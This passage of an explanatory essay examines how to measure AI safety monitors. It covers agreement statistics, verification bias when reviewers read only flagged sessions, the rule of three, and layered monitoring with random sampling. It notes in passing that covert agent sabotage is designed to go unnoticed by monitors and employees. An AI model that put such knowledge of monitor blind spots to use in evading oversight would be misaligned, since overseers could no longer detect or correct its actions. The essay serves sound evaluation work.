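On the Landis and Koch scale, a kappa of 0 to 0.20 means slight agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out that Landis and Koch acknowledged these cut-offs were arbitrary. Other statisticians have chosen different ones. Fleiss, for example, rated anything above 0.75 as excellent.

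Moving the cutoffs between the labels would not help, since the same monitor in the table goes from "almost perfect" to "slight" as dangerous sessions become rarer. Different monitors can also have the same kappa. A monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% has a kappa of 0.57 when 1% of sessions are dangerous. One with the same sensitivity but a false-positive rate of 0.01% also has a kappa of 0.57 when 0.01% of sessions are dangerous. The second monitor raises a hundredth as many false alarms, but a reader who saw only the kappas would think the two equally good.

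At a base rate of 0.01%, a monitor with 80% sensitivity can raise at most 17 false alarms per million sessions for its kappa to count as "almost perfect". At a base rate of 10%, it can raise about 13,000.

Studies of language models still use the labels. *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026) applies them to a model that identifies drug problems in child welfare records, and *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) applies them to physicians' verdicts on medical answers. Both also report an adjusted coefficient because kappa depends on prevalence, but this doesn't make the labels for kappa any more meaningful.

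### The two paradoxes

In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two results that they called paradoxes. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) illustrates both with invented tables of 100 cases each, and four of these tables appear here.

| Table | Both yes | Only A says yes | Only B says yes | Both no | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
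| Yes and no about equally common | 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 85% | 0.70 |
| Yes much more common | 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 85% | 0.32 |
| Raters say yes about equally often | 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 60% | 0.13 |
| A says yes twice as often as B | 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 60% | 0.26 |

The upper two rows show that raters can agree equally often and still have very different kappas if one answer is much more common. The same happens with the monitor, where the common answer is "harmless" instead of "yes". Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, which is high when both raters use one answer for most cases.

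The lower two rows show that kappa can be higher for raters who differ more over how common the behaviour is. Rater A says yes to 60 cases in both rows, while B says yes to 70 in one and 30 in the other. When B says yes to 30, both raters say yes to 25 of the same cases, compared with 18 expected by chance. When B says yes to 70, they both say yes to 45, compared with 42 expected by chance. Kappa is supposed to measure agreement beyond what the raters' totals would produce by chance, so it is higher when B says yes to 30.

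This effect can be very small when yes answers are rare. Suppose two monitors read 1,000 sessions, flag the same 20, and disagree on 60 others. If each monitor flags 30 of those 60, kappa is 0.37. If one monitor flags all 60, kappa is 0.38.

### PABAK and AC1

Statisticians have proposed several replacements for kappa that stay high when one answer dominates. Byrt, Bishop and Carlin suggested the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, in 1993. It assumes that chance agreement is always 50%, which turns the formula into

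PABAK = 2 × observed agreement − 1

The monitor in the running example has a prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) of 0.98. Despite its name, PABAK doesn't use the prevalence. It is raw agreement on a different scale, so any two tables with the same raw agreement have the same PABAK.

Kilem Gwet makes a more elaborate argument for the coefficient AC1, objecting that kappa miscalculates chance agreement by treating every verdict as a possible guess. Gwet argues that raters agree by chance only when at least one of them is unsure and answers at random, and most verdicts on clear cases are not random. Two raters who toss coins agree half the time, so on this argument chance agreement should never exceed 50%. Kappa's chance term can reach 100%, and it is 98.98% in the running example.

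AC1 sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two raters' shares of yes verdicts. Gwet reasons that about 4π(1 − π) of verdicts are guesses and that half of all guesses agree. The share of guesses is 100% when yes and no are equally common and close to zero when nearly all verdicts are alike. In the running example, π is 0.51%, so the assumed share of guesses is 2% and chance agreement is 1%. AC1 is 0.99.

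AC1 can be high even when evaluators hardly agree on which cases belong to the rare category. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators read 57 medical trials and recorded whether each had randomised individuals or whole communities. All three agreed on 84.2% of the trials. Kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. Zec and colleagues considered AC1 the more plausible figure and concluded that it might always be appropriate to use it. But one evaluator never chose "community", and the other two chose it for four and six trials. The 84.2% implies that those two both chose it for only one trial. The high AC1 therefore reflects agreement that most trials randomised individuals.

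Wongpakaran et al. (2013) report similar cases among psychiatric diagnoses in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which Gwet co-authored. Two raters assessed the same ten patients for dependent personality disorder. One diagnosed it once and the other never did, giving a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.89. They consider it an advantage of AC1 that it stays close to the percentage of agreement. When the behaviour is rare, this is a problem, because a coefficient close to raw agreement will be high for any rater who nearly always says no.

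We can see this by comparing the running example's monitor with three others. One flags 1% of sessions at random, one never flags anything, and one is far better than the original, with the same sensitivity but a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

| Monitor | Dangerous sessions caught | False alarms | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 80 | 9,999 | 0.016 | 0.97996 | 0.98988 |
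| Flags 1% at random | 1 | 9,999 | 0 | 0.97980 | 0.98980 |
| Never flags | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.99980 | 0.99990 |
| False-positive rate of 0.01% | 80 | 100 | 0.57 | 0.99976 | 0.99988 |

PABAK and AC1 rank the silent program highest, above even the excellent monitor. They also score the running example's monitor almost the same as one that picks sessions at random. Kappa is zero for both useless monitors, the silent program and the random one, and it ranks the other two correctly.

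Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend another coefficient, the B-statistic, which compares the squares of the two agreement cells with the products of the raters' totals. It has the same defect here, with values of 0.990 for the monitor and 0.9999 for the silent program.

Gwet is right that a monitor passing an obviously harmless session is not guessing at random. But AC1 corrects only for raters who guess evenly between yes and no. When almost every session is harmless, the uninformative rater to worry about is one that says no by default, and AC1 does not correct for it.

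AC1 also needs its own scale. Wongpakaran and colleagues apply the Landis and Koch labels to it and note that some pairs of raters move up from "moderate" to "substantial". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying these labels to AC1 because its values are not comparable with those of kappa.

Krippendorff's alpha, which can handle any number of raters, behaves much more like kappa. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For two raters giving yes-or-no verdicts in a large sample, the expected disagreement is 2π(1 − π), the same quantity that AC1 uses as chance *agreement*. The monitor's alpha is 1 − 0.010019 / 0.010127 = 0.011, and the silent program's is almost zero. Alpha is a little lower than kappa because it pools the two raters' verdicts before calculating chance disagreement,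 so a difference in how often they say yes doesn't raise the score.

### Agreement on yes and agreement on no

de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, would rather abandon the single coefficient and report agreement separately for each answer. Let a be the number of cases where both raters say yes, d the number where both say no, and b and c the two kinds of disagreement. Then

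positive agreement = 2a / (2a + b + c)

negative agreement = 2d / (2d + b + c)

In their example, two rheumatologists compare X-rays of 46 patients to see whether joint damage has progressed. They agree on 38 patients whether or not they know which X-ray came first, but kappa is 0.45 when they know and 0.63 when they don't. (De Vet and colleagues made up the individual counts to resemble a real study.) The separate figures for positive and negative agreement explain the difference. When the rheumatologists know the order, they see progression in about 80% of patients, and positive agreement is 89% but negative agreement is only 56%. When they don't know the order, they see progression in 37%, and positive agreement is 76% and negative agreement is 86%.

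For the monitor and the reference standard, positive agreement is 160 / (160 + 9,999 + 20) = 1.6%, and negative agreement is 99.5%. For the silent program, the corresponding figures are 0% and 99.995%. Reporting both measures shows that agreement is high on harmless labels and low on dangerous ones.

Positive agreement is almost identical to kappa here, at 0.0157 and 0.0155. To see why, we can write kappa in terms of the four cells:

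kappa = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]

When nearly every case is harmless, d is far larger than a, b and c, so b + d and c + d are roughly d, and bc is usually negligible beside ad. The d then cancels, and kappa is approximately 2a / (2a + b + c). Nearly all the agreement about harmless sessions is expected by chance, so removing chance agreement leaves only the agreement about dangerous ones.

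This is also the formula for F1, which the previous section showed to be 0.016 for the same monitor. When one answer is rare enough, kappa and the F1 for that answer are practically the same number, so choosing kappa over F1 gives no protection against class imbalance. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) overlooks this. The study compared AI judges with human raters on whether chatbots respond safely to users with psychosis, for example by not endorsing a delusion. It chose kappa over F1 because it considered kappa robust to class imbalance, and reported kappas of 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi.

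When one rater is a reference standard, positive agreement is much less informative to a developer than precision and sensitivity reported separately. De Vet and colleagues interpret positive agreement as the probability that a second clinician will say yes if the first one does, which works when the two clinicians are interchangeable. But the probability that the reference standard confirms a monitor's flag is 0.8% (precision), while the probability that the monitor flags a dangerous session is 80% (sensitivity). The positive agreement of 1.6% is a weighted average of the two, and it lies close to 0.8% because there are about a hundred times as many flags as dangerous sessions.

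### Is dependence on the base rate a defect?

De Vet and colleagues see kappa as a relative measure that people mistake for an absolute one. In their analogy, scales with an error of half a kilogram distinguish adults well, because adults' weights differ by tens of kilograms, but are useless for newborn babies. Kappa likewise measures disagreement relative to the variation in the sample. They argue that a clinician who wants to know whether a colleague would reach the same diagnosis needs an absolute measure, because the clinician isn't interested in that variation.

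The statistician Werner Vach defended kappa's dependence on the base rate in *The dependence of Cohen's kappa on the prevalence does not matter* (2005). Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and chance agreement is higher when most cases are alike, so a coefficient that corrects for chance must depend on the base rate. On this view, anyone who objects to that dependence is asking for a different measure.

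Vach's defence of kappa is largely right for monitors. When the base rate drops from 50% to 0.01%, the monitor's precision falls from 98.8% to 0.8%, and kappa falls from 0.79 to 0.016. PABAK rises from 0.79 to 0.98, even though almost every flag is now false. De Vet and colleagues also make an exception that covers monitors, accepting a relative measure such as kappa when a test is meant to pick out the abnormal cases in a large population.

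The dependence does matter if someone wants to know whether the monitor itself has changed. A developer who finds a kappa of 0.83 in testing and 0.13 in use cannot tell from those figures whether the monitor has got worse or the behaviour is simply rarer. Sensitivity and specificity answer that question. They also let the developer predict kappa at any base rate, since

kappa = 2p(1 − p)(sensitivity + specificity − 1) / (p + q − 2pq)

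where p is the base rate and q is the share of sessions that the monitor flags.

### What studies of language models report

Many studies report several coefficients. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) gives kappa, PABAK, AC1 and Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters. If yes and no are both reasonably common, the choice of coefficient hardly matters. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) tested models on 53 papers, of which a human reviewer had included 38 and excluded 15. In one comparison, kappa was 0.78 and PABAK was 0.81. When the coefficients diverge, researchers have to decide which to rely on, and several have chosen the one that makes agreement look better.

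One example comes from *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in the reasoning of AI research agents as hypotheses, tests, evidence and so on, and marked the links between them. Three experts then reviewed the labels in 25 of the 626 records. The experts agreed with one another 92.6% of the time, but their average kappa was 0.067. Ríos-García and colleagues say kappa was low because nearly all the labels were correct, and rely instead on PABAK, which was 0.853. The experts agreed with the model even more often than with one another, 95.7% of the time.

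The PABAK of 0.853 is the 92.6% agreement rescaled, so it adds no new information. The figures for pairs of experts are more revealing. Two experts both reviewed 415 labelled steps and agreed on 98.8% of them, but their kappa was −0.006. This is possible only if one expert rejected two labels, the other rejected three, and they rejected none in common. Another pair rejected 39 and 4 labels out of 542, again with none in common.

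With so few rejections, kappa is very unstable. If the first pair had agreed on just one rejection, their kappa would have been 0.40 instead of −0.006. The low values therefore do not prove that the experts were careless, but they do mean that the study has hardly any evidence that experts can recognise a wrong label. Neither PABAK nor raw agreement can supply that evidence.

The experts were judging whether the model's labels were correct, so the 95.7% is evidently the share of labels they accepted. It supports the claim that experts seldom object to the labels. The paper also takes it as a sign that the model performs slightly above the level of agreement among experts, but this follows from the arithmetic. If each expert rejects 4.3% of labels, independently of the others, any two experts will agree on only 91.8% of labels, compared with the 95.7% on which each agrees with the model. A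 model could exceed human agreement in this way whenever experts object to different labels.

*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) reports an even larger gap between agreement and kappa. Two groups of people scored medical conversations for quality, and on one score they agreed 97.05% of the time with a kappa of −0.01. The paper's explanation, that over 90% of conversations received the top score, accounts for the low kappa but doesn't show whether the raters could identify the few poor conversations.

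Political scientists face a similar problem, because they often look for uncommon themes in large collections of text. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated the labelling from 14 published studies, using three human coders and 13 language models to label 100 texts from each study. In four of the studies, fewer than 14% of the human labels were positive. The coders agreed with each other more than 85% of the time in all four, but alpha was below 0.45. Positive agreement can be calculated from those two figures.

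| Theme | Positive labels | Raw agreement | Alpha | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate as a security issue | 13% | 87% | 0.43 | 50% |
| Dysfunction in Western countries | 10% | 89% | 0.39 | 45% |
| Allocation of funds | 14% | 85% | 0.38 | 46% |
| Commercial issues | 9% | 90% | 0.37 | 42% |

When one coder found the theme in a text, another coder found it there only about half the time or less. The raw agreement of 85% to 90% covers all the texts, so it is a poor guide to agreement on the ones the researchers were looking for. Nakamura and colleagues point out that their coders had no training or practice round, and that with 100 texts a single label can change alpha considerably. For commercial issues, changing one coder's no to a third yes would raise alpha from 0.37 to 0.43. The low alphas therefore do not show that the coders were incompetent.

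The same pattern appears when a model judges the same material repeatedly. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether a chatbot's answers were safe, then asked again about translations of those answers into five languages. On questions about topics such as financial advice, Command-A gave matching verdicts 98.67% of the time, but its alpha was 0.09. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that such high agreement reflects how common one verdict is rather than how reliable the judge is.

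GPT-4o mini matched itself 100% of the time and its alpha was undefined, which happens only if a judge gives every answer the same verdict. The judge with the highest raw agreement therefore did not distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest raw agreement, 80%, and the highest alpha, 0.58. These figures aren't enough to call Haiku the most reliable of the six, because alpha depends on how often each verdict occurs, and Haiku judged most of the answers unsafe while the others seldom did.

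Mohtadi and Demartini (2026), in *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, went further and made AC1 their main measure. They studied how well models judge whether a document is relevant to a search, and grouped similar cases into clusters. They rejected kappa because it "collapses" towards zero in clusters where nearly every document has the same label. But if 5 documents in a cluster of 100 are relevant and the model labels all 100 irrelevant, kappa is 0 and AC1 is 0.95. A kappa of zero is sometimes correct, and in such cases AC1 would hide the failures that an analysis by cluster is meant to find.

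Some studies report only raw agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 13 such studies comparing AI judges with medical experts, with median agreement of 83%. That figure may be very good, or no better than a judge would achieve by always giving the same answer, depending on how often the experts gave that answer.

### Comparing raters on the same sample

Kappa works best for comparing several raters who judged the same cases, since the base rate is then the same for all. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Demo*, had three small language models read a chatbot's medical answers and label, among other things, whether each answer recommended a laboratory test or a specialist, which few did.

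| Models compared | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and OLMo | 97.58% | 0.000 |
| Llama and Qwen | 96.22% | 0.000 |
| OLMo and Qwen | 96.24% | 0.375 |

Llama and Qwen agree as often as OLMo and Qwen do, but kappa shows that only OLMo and Qwen tend to mark the same answers yes. The figures are what we would expect if Llama almost never marked an answer yes. In that case, Qwen would have marked about 3.8% of answers yes and OLMo 2.4%, with 1.2% marked yes by both. Raw agreement alone would have made Llama look like a better match for OLMo than Qwen is.

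Nakamura and colleagues also use alpha in this way. In the seven studies where their human coders agreed best, the average alpha between coders was 0.61, and the average between model and coder was between 0.47 and 0.64 for every model except the oldest. In the other seven studies, the coders' average was 0.28 and the models' averages were between 0.29 and 0.44. Within each study, the models and coders read the same texts, so these comparisons support the conclusion that recent models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. The texts and themes differed between the two groups of studies, so the lower alpha in the second group doesn't show that the coders were less careful.

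Even on a single sample, kappa can rank monitors in an order that a developer may not want. A monitor that caught only 10 of the 100 dangerous sessions and raised no false alarms would have a kappa of 0.18. The monitor in the running example catches 80 but has a kappa of 0.016 because of its 9,999 false alarms. A developer who fears sabotage and can check all the flags would much prefer the second monitor.

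Kappa also needs some positive cases. If two people read the same 1,000 random sessions at a base rate of 0.01%, there is a 90% chance that none is dangerous. If both then label every session harmless, chance agreement is 100% and kappa is 0 / 0, which is undefined. Wongpakaran and colleagues nevertheless list a kappa of 1.000 for several disorders that neither rater diagnosed in anyone. A reader who saw only those coefficients would think the raters had recognised the disorders perfectly.

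The remedy is to print the full table. For the Wongpakaran raters and narcissistic personality disorder, one such table shows 0 patients diagnosed by both raters, 0 by only one and 19 by neither, so a reader can see that it is not evidence that they can diagnose the disorder. With the four counts, a reader can calculate kappa, PABAK, AC1 and positive agreement, and also see how few cases those figures are based on. Byrt and colleagues proposed publishing two indices alongside kappa for a similar reason, one for the imbalance between yes and no, (a − d) / N, and one for the difference between the raters, (b − c) / N, where N is the number of cases. A reader can reconstruct the table from these indices, raw agreement and N, but only if the figures are not rounded. In the running example, raw agreement rounds to 0.99 and the first index to −0.99, and from those figures a reader would calculate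 that the monitor caught no dangerous sessions.

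## What goes unseen when people review only what the monitor flags?

Filling in the full table requires counting the dangerous sessions that the monitor didn't flag, which means reading unflagged sessions. Reviewers seldom read any, because flagged sessions are much more likely to be dangerous.

Suppose that in the running example reviewers check all 10,079 flags and judge every one correctly. This is what they know afterwards:

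| | Found dangerous | Found harmless | Unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 9,999 | 0 |
| Not flagged | 0 | 0 | 989,921 |

The monitor flagged all 80 of the dangerous sessions that reviewers read, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%. Its true sensitivity is 80%, because it missed another 20 dangerous sessions that they never read. A monitor that caught only 8 of the 100 would also appear to have a sensitivity of 100%, since reviewers would see only those 8. Specificity appears to be 0%, because every harmless session they read was a false alarm. The error in sensitivity is easier to miss, since nobody would believe a specificity of 0%.

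Statisticians call it verification bias when the monitor's own verdict decides which sessions people check against the reference standard. Reading a few unflagged sessions does not remove the bias, as *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) shows with an invented medical test. The test has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 100 of 1,000 people have the disease. If doctors verify everyone who tests positive but only a tenth of those who test negative, they find all 80 cases the test detected but only 2 of the 20 it missed. Sensitivity then appears to be 98% (80/82) and specificity 47%.

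Precision is unaffected in both examples because it depends only on flagged cases, and people checked all of them. The estimate can still be wrong if reviewers read only some of the flags, as they do at Anthropic. If the filters that select those flags favour the most suspicious records, the share of selected records that turn out to be dangerous will overstate the monitor's precision.

### The correction of Begg and Greenes

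In 1983, Begg and Greenes published a correction that works if reviewers have checked at least some unflagged cases. It scales up what they found in each group to the size of that group:

sensitivity = (F × f) / (F × f + U × u)

Here F and U are the numbers of flagged and unflagged sessions, and f and u are the shares of reviewed sessions in each group that were dangerous. Suppose the reviewers in the running example also read 100,000 randomly chosen unflagged sessions and find two dangerous ones. The estimated number of misses is then 989,921 × 2/100,000, or about 20, and the estimated sensitivity is 80/100, which matches the true value.

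The correction can be large. Alonzo applies it to a study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain, who all had an ultrasound scan of the heart under stress. Doctors then used angiography, the reference standard, to check 50 of the 80 patients with positive scans and 28 of the 407 with negative ones. They found coronary disease in 43 of the 50 and 15 of the 28, so the uncorrected sensitivity is 43/58, or 74.1%. Applying those rates to all 487 patients gives an estimated 80 × 43/50 = 68.8 diseased patients with positive scans and 407 × 15/28 = 218 with negative ones, so the corrected sensitivity is 68.8/286.8, or 24.0%.

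Whether 24.0% is closer to the truth depends on how the doctors chose those 28 patients. The formula assumes that, among patients with the same test result, the choice of whom to check did not depend on who was ill. If the doctors picked patients who worried them for other reasons, disease was probably more common among the 28 than among the 379 they left unchecked, and the formula overstates the misses. de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, point out that researchers cannot test this assumption with the data they have. They recommend multiple imputation, which fills in each missing diagnosis several times using everything recorded about similar patients, not just their test results. This method still assumes that nothing unrecorded influenced the choice.

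Without that assumption, the data may barely narrow the range of possible sensitivities. Alonzo describes a method by Kosinski and Barnhart for calculating that range from every possible combination of diagnoses for the unchecked patients. In the heart study, sensitivity could be as low as 10%, if all 379 unchecked patients with negative scans were ill and all 30 with positive scans were healthy. If the reverse were true, it would be 83%. For the monitor whose reviewers read only what it flags, sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.008% to 100%.

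A developer could easily break the assumption of random sampling by following up on complaints. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 unflagged sessions that employees had found odd, and two were dangerous. If the developer treated these as a random sample, it would estimate 1,980 misses and a sensitivity of 3.9%, when the monitor actually catches 80% of dangerous sessions.

Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, recommend checking a randomly chosen share of the people who test negative. In their own prostate cancer trial, 221 of the 403 men with complete results tested negative on all three screening tests. Only one of the 221 had a biopsy, which he was given because software had spotted a lesion on his scan. The formula that adjusts for verification bias applies his result to the other 220, so if his biopsy had found cancer,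 it would have counted all 221 as having cancer.

Randomly choosing which sessions to review guarantees that the assumption holds, and AI developers can do this more easily than doctors can, because reading an unflagged session does not injure anyone. Developers can also use stratified sampling, reading more of the unflagged sessions with high suspicion scores, if they weight the results to account for each session's chance of selection.

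But random selection does not make the estimate precise. In the running example, 100,000 random reviews would find two of the 20 missed sessions on average, but the number found would vary by chance.

| Dangerous sessions found | Estimated misses | Estimated sensitivity | Chance of this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 12% |
| 1 | 10 | 89% | 27% |
| 2 | 20 | 80% | 29% |
| 3 | 30 | 73% | 19% |
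| 4 | 40 | 67% | 9% |

Medical screening studies have the same weakness. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, simulated studies of 5,000 people in which doctors checked the true disease status of 10%, mostly those with high test results. The test's true AUROC was 0.75, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. A study of 100 people in which doctors check everyone would be about as precise.

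### The rule of three

The correction is least trustworthy when reviewers find no misses at all. Cronin and Vickers discuss a study of a test for cervical cancer in which 122 of 435 participants had the reference examination. None of the checked participants with a negative test had the disease, so the corrected sensitivity was 100%. One missed case would have reduced it to 70%. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, does not help, because resampling data with no misses can never produce one.

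A better approach is to ask how many misses could exist without the reviewers having found any. If a share p of unflagged sessions is dangerous, the chance that n random reviews find none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The earlier figure of 37,500 harmless sessions without a false alarm follows from the same rule, since 3/37,500 is 0.008%.

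Applied to the 989,921 unflagged sessions in the running example, the rule gives these limits:

| Random reviews with no finds | Highest plausible share dangerous | Misses still possible | Lowest plausible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2,970 | 2.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 297 | 21% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 | 73% |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | 20 | 80% |

Finding no misses in a random sample of 1,000 unflagged sessions barely helps distinguish a good monitor from a bad one. If there were 20 misses among all the unflagged sessions, a sample of that size would contain none of them 98% of the time. If there were 200, which would put the monitor's sensitivity at 29%, the sample would still contain none 82% of the time.

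To rule out more than 20 misses, reviewers would have to check roughly 150,000 randomly chosen sessions and find no misses. At half an hour each, that is 75,000 hours, or more than 37 years of one person's working time. The monitor in the running example would probably fail this test, because the sample would include about three of its 20 misses. A monitor would have a good chance of passing only if it missed no more than one or two sessions in the million.

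### Letting a second monitor read the sample

Since people cannot read that much, a developer can have another monitor read it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layers of the company's internal monitoring as of October. The first layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. The next layers are, in order, a language model reviewer, an AI agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and a human response. The probes pass what they flag to the language model reviewer, along with a random 5% of what they clear.

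Because that 5% is random, it satisfies the assumption behind the Begg and Greenes formula. Each confirmed dangerous session in it represents about 20 dangerous sessions that the first layer cleared. If the first layer were the monitor in the running example, it would clear 989,921 sessions and pass on about 49,500 of them. On average, these would include one of the 20 dangerous sessions the monitor missed, with a 36% chance of including none.

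If the second layer finds nothing in the random 5%, there could still be up to about 60 misses (3/0.05). This limit is the same for any amount of traffic, so the evidence improves as sessions accumulate. Sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 57% with 80 confirmed catches in a million sessions, but only as low as 93% with 800 in ten million.

These limits hold only if the second layer detects every dangerous session it receives. The random 5% measures how often the second layer flags sessions the first has cleared, which can be higher or lower than the rate of dangerous sessions among them. A second layer with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag about 496 of the 49,500 sessions, nearly all of them wrongly. Treating every flag as correct and multiplying by 20 would give an estimate of almost 10,000 dangerous sessions missed by the first layer, instead of 20. Later layers or human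 reviewers therefore have to confirm the flags before anyone counts them.

Sessions that both layers wrongly clear are harder to deal with because they are never counted as misses. If the second layer also cleared all 20 sessions that the first one missed, the random 5% would never reveal a miss, however long it ran. The random 5% also can't reveal dangerous sessions that the first layer flags and the second then clears. To find either kind, people would have to read a random sample of what the second layer clears.

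OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic as a part of its evaluation, separate from tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. These audits could reveal behaviour that all the monitoring layers missed, if the auditors choose sessions at random from everything the layers cleared and do not rely on a similar model to judge them.

### When people read everything

If the behaviour is common enough, people can read every session and compare their findings with the monitor's. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) did this in *Catching One in Five* for an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An AI judge scored each test conversation, and an automated gate then passed or failed it. In a batch of 100 conversations the gate failed none, so people reviewing only failures would have missed all 23 distinct defects that human review confirmed.

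The gate caught 0 of 23 defects, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 13% on its sensitivity. In a smaller batch, it had caught 2 of 9 recurring problems, or 22%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 55%. The title's "one in five" is a rough estimate across batches that counted different things.

Many of the defects were visible only when the reviewer compared one part of a conversation with another. In one test, the customer asked what was in the cart, then mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. To judge the agent's response, a reviewer has to remember whether the cart contains dairy, but the judge scored only whether the agent understood the request, used the brand's tone of voice, and personalised its answers.

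The judge had nevertheless written 125 notes about suspected bugs in 220 conversations, and 114 of them described problems with confirming an order or with the contents of the cart. It had no suitable category for these, and marked 113 of the 114 as problems with brand voice. None of the notes made the gate fail a conversation, because the gate did not use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke one of a few fixed rules.

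Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the misses happened because the judge's notes were not connected to the gate, not because the judge failed to detect the behaviour. That explains the zero, but it does not show that the judge would make a good monitor. It wrote notes on 57% of the conversations, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many harmless conversations it would have flagged. Connecting the notes to the gate might have prevented many misses but caused many false alarms.

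Evaluators should measure an AI monitor's sensitivity at the point where someone would act. Testing the judge's notes would have given a much better result than testing the gate, but only the gate could stop anything. GovAI criticized Anthropic's published tests on the same grounds.

A flag rate of zero also can't be used to estimate how common the defects are. If a gate raised no false alarms and caught one in five defective conversations, a flag rate of 10% would imply that 50% of conversations were defective. But when the flag rate is zero, dividing it by the gate's sensitivity gives an estimate of zero, even if the gate misses most defects.

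The program that generated the test conversations was weighted towards complicated orders, so defects of the kind the gate misses were probably more common than in real use. This helped the reviewers find many defects in only 100 conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 had been defective, reviewers reading 100 would have had a 99% chance of finding no defects, and the gate would have appeared to miss nothing.

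### Comparing the flags with employees' reports

Another way to look for misses is to collect dangerous cases that people discovered without the monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that the monitor of its internal coding agents had flagged everything employees had independently reported, as well as cases nobody had reported. OpenAI also said it could not yet measure the monitor's misses with confidence.

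Ecologists use the same reasoning to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them and later make a second catch. If 80% of the second catch is marked, they infer that the first catch contained 80% of the fish in the lake. This method is called capture-recapture, and its formula is

total ≈ (number on first list × number on second list) / number on both

Suppose the monitor has 80 confirmed catches, and employees report 10 dangerous sessions, 8 of which the monitor had flagged. The estimated total number of dangerous sessions is 80 × 10 / 8 = 100, so the monitor missed an estimated 20. If the monitor had flagged all 10, the estimate would be 80, with no misses.

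The number of reports is the first limit on what a perfect overlap can show. If a monitor catches all of k independently reported sessions, the lowest sensitivity plausible at 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/k), which is 55% for 5 reports, 74% for 10 and 86% for 20.

The inference also holds only if the monitor is as likely to catch dangerous sessions that employees report as those they don't. This would be true, for instance, if every dangerous session were equally likely to be reported and the reports did not depend on the flags. But employees probably notice the conspicuous cases, such as an agent deleting their files, and these are likely to be the easiest for a monitor to catch as well.

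Suppose that 60 of the 100 dangerous sessions are conspicuous and 40 are quiet, as covert sabotage is designed to be. The monitor catches all 60 conspicuous sessions and 20 of the quiet ones, so its sensitivity is 80%. Employees report 20 of the conspicuous sessions and none of the quiet ones. The monitor has flagged every reported session, so the calculation gives a sensitivity of at least 86%. The reports would be the same if the monitor missed every quiet session and had a sensitivity of 60%.

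Estimates based on the overlap between two human readers can be too low in the same way. To check their own labels, Zhang and colleagues had two people independently read the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 on both lists. Capture-recapture estimates a total of 15 × 9 / 8, or about 17 defective conversations, only one more than the 16 the readers had marked between them. But if some defects are hard for anyone to spot in a transcript, both readers will tend to miss them, and the true number is higher.

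OpenAI's result is therefore good evidence that its monitor catches the kinds of misbehaviour employees notice, but weak evidence about other kinds, so the company was right to be cautious about misses. A random sample makes a better second list than employees' reports, because a session is equally likely to be sampled whether or not its misbehaviour is easy to notice. But the rule of three shows that finding any dangerous sessions this way takes a great many reviews.

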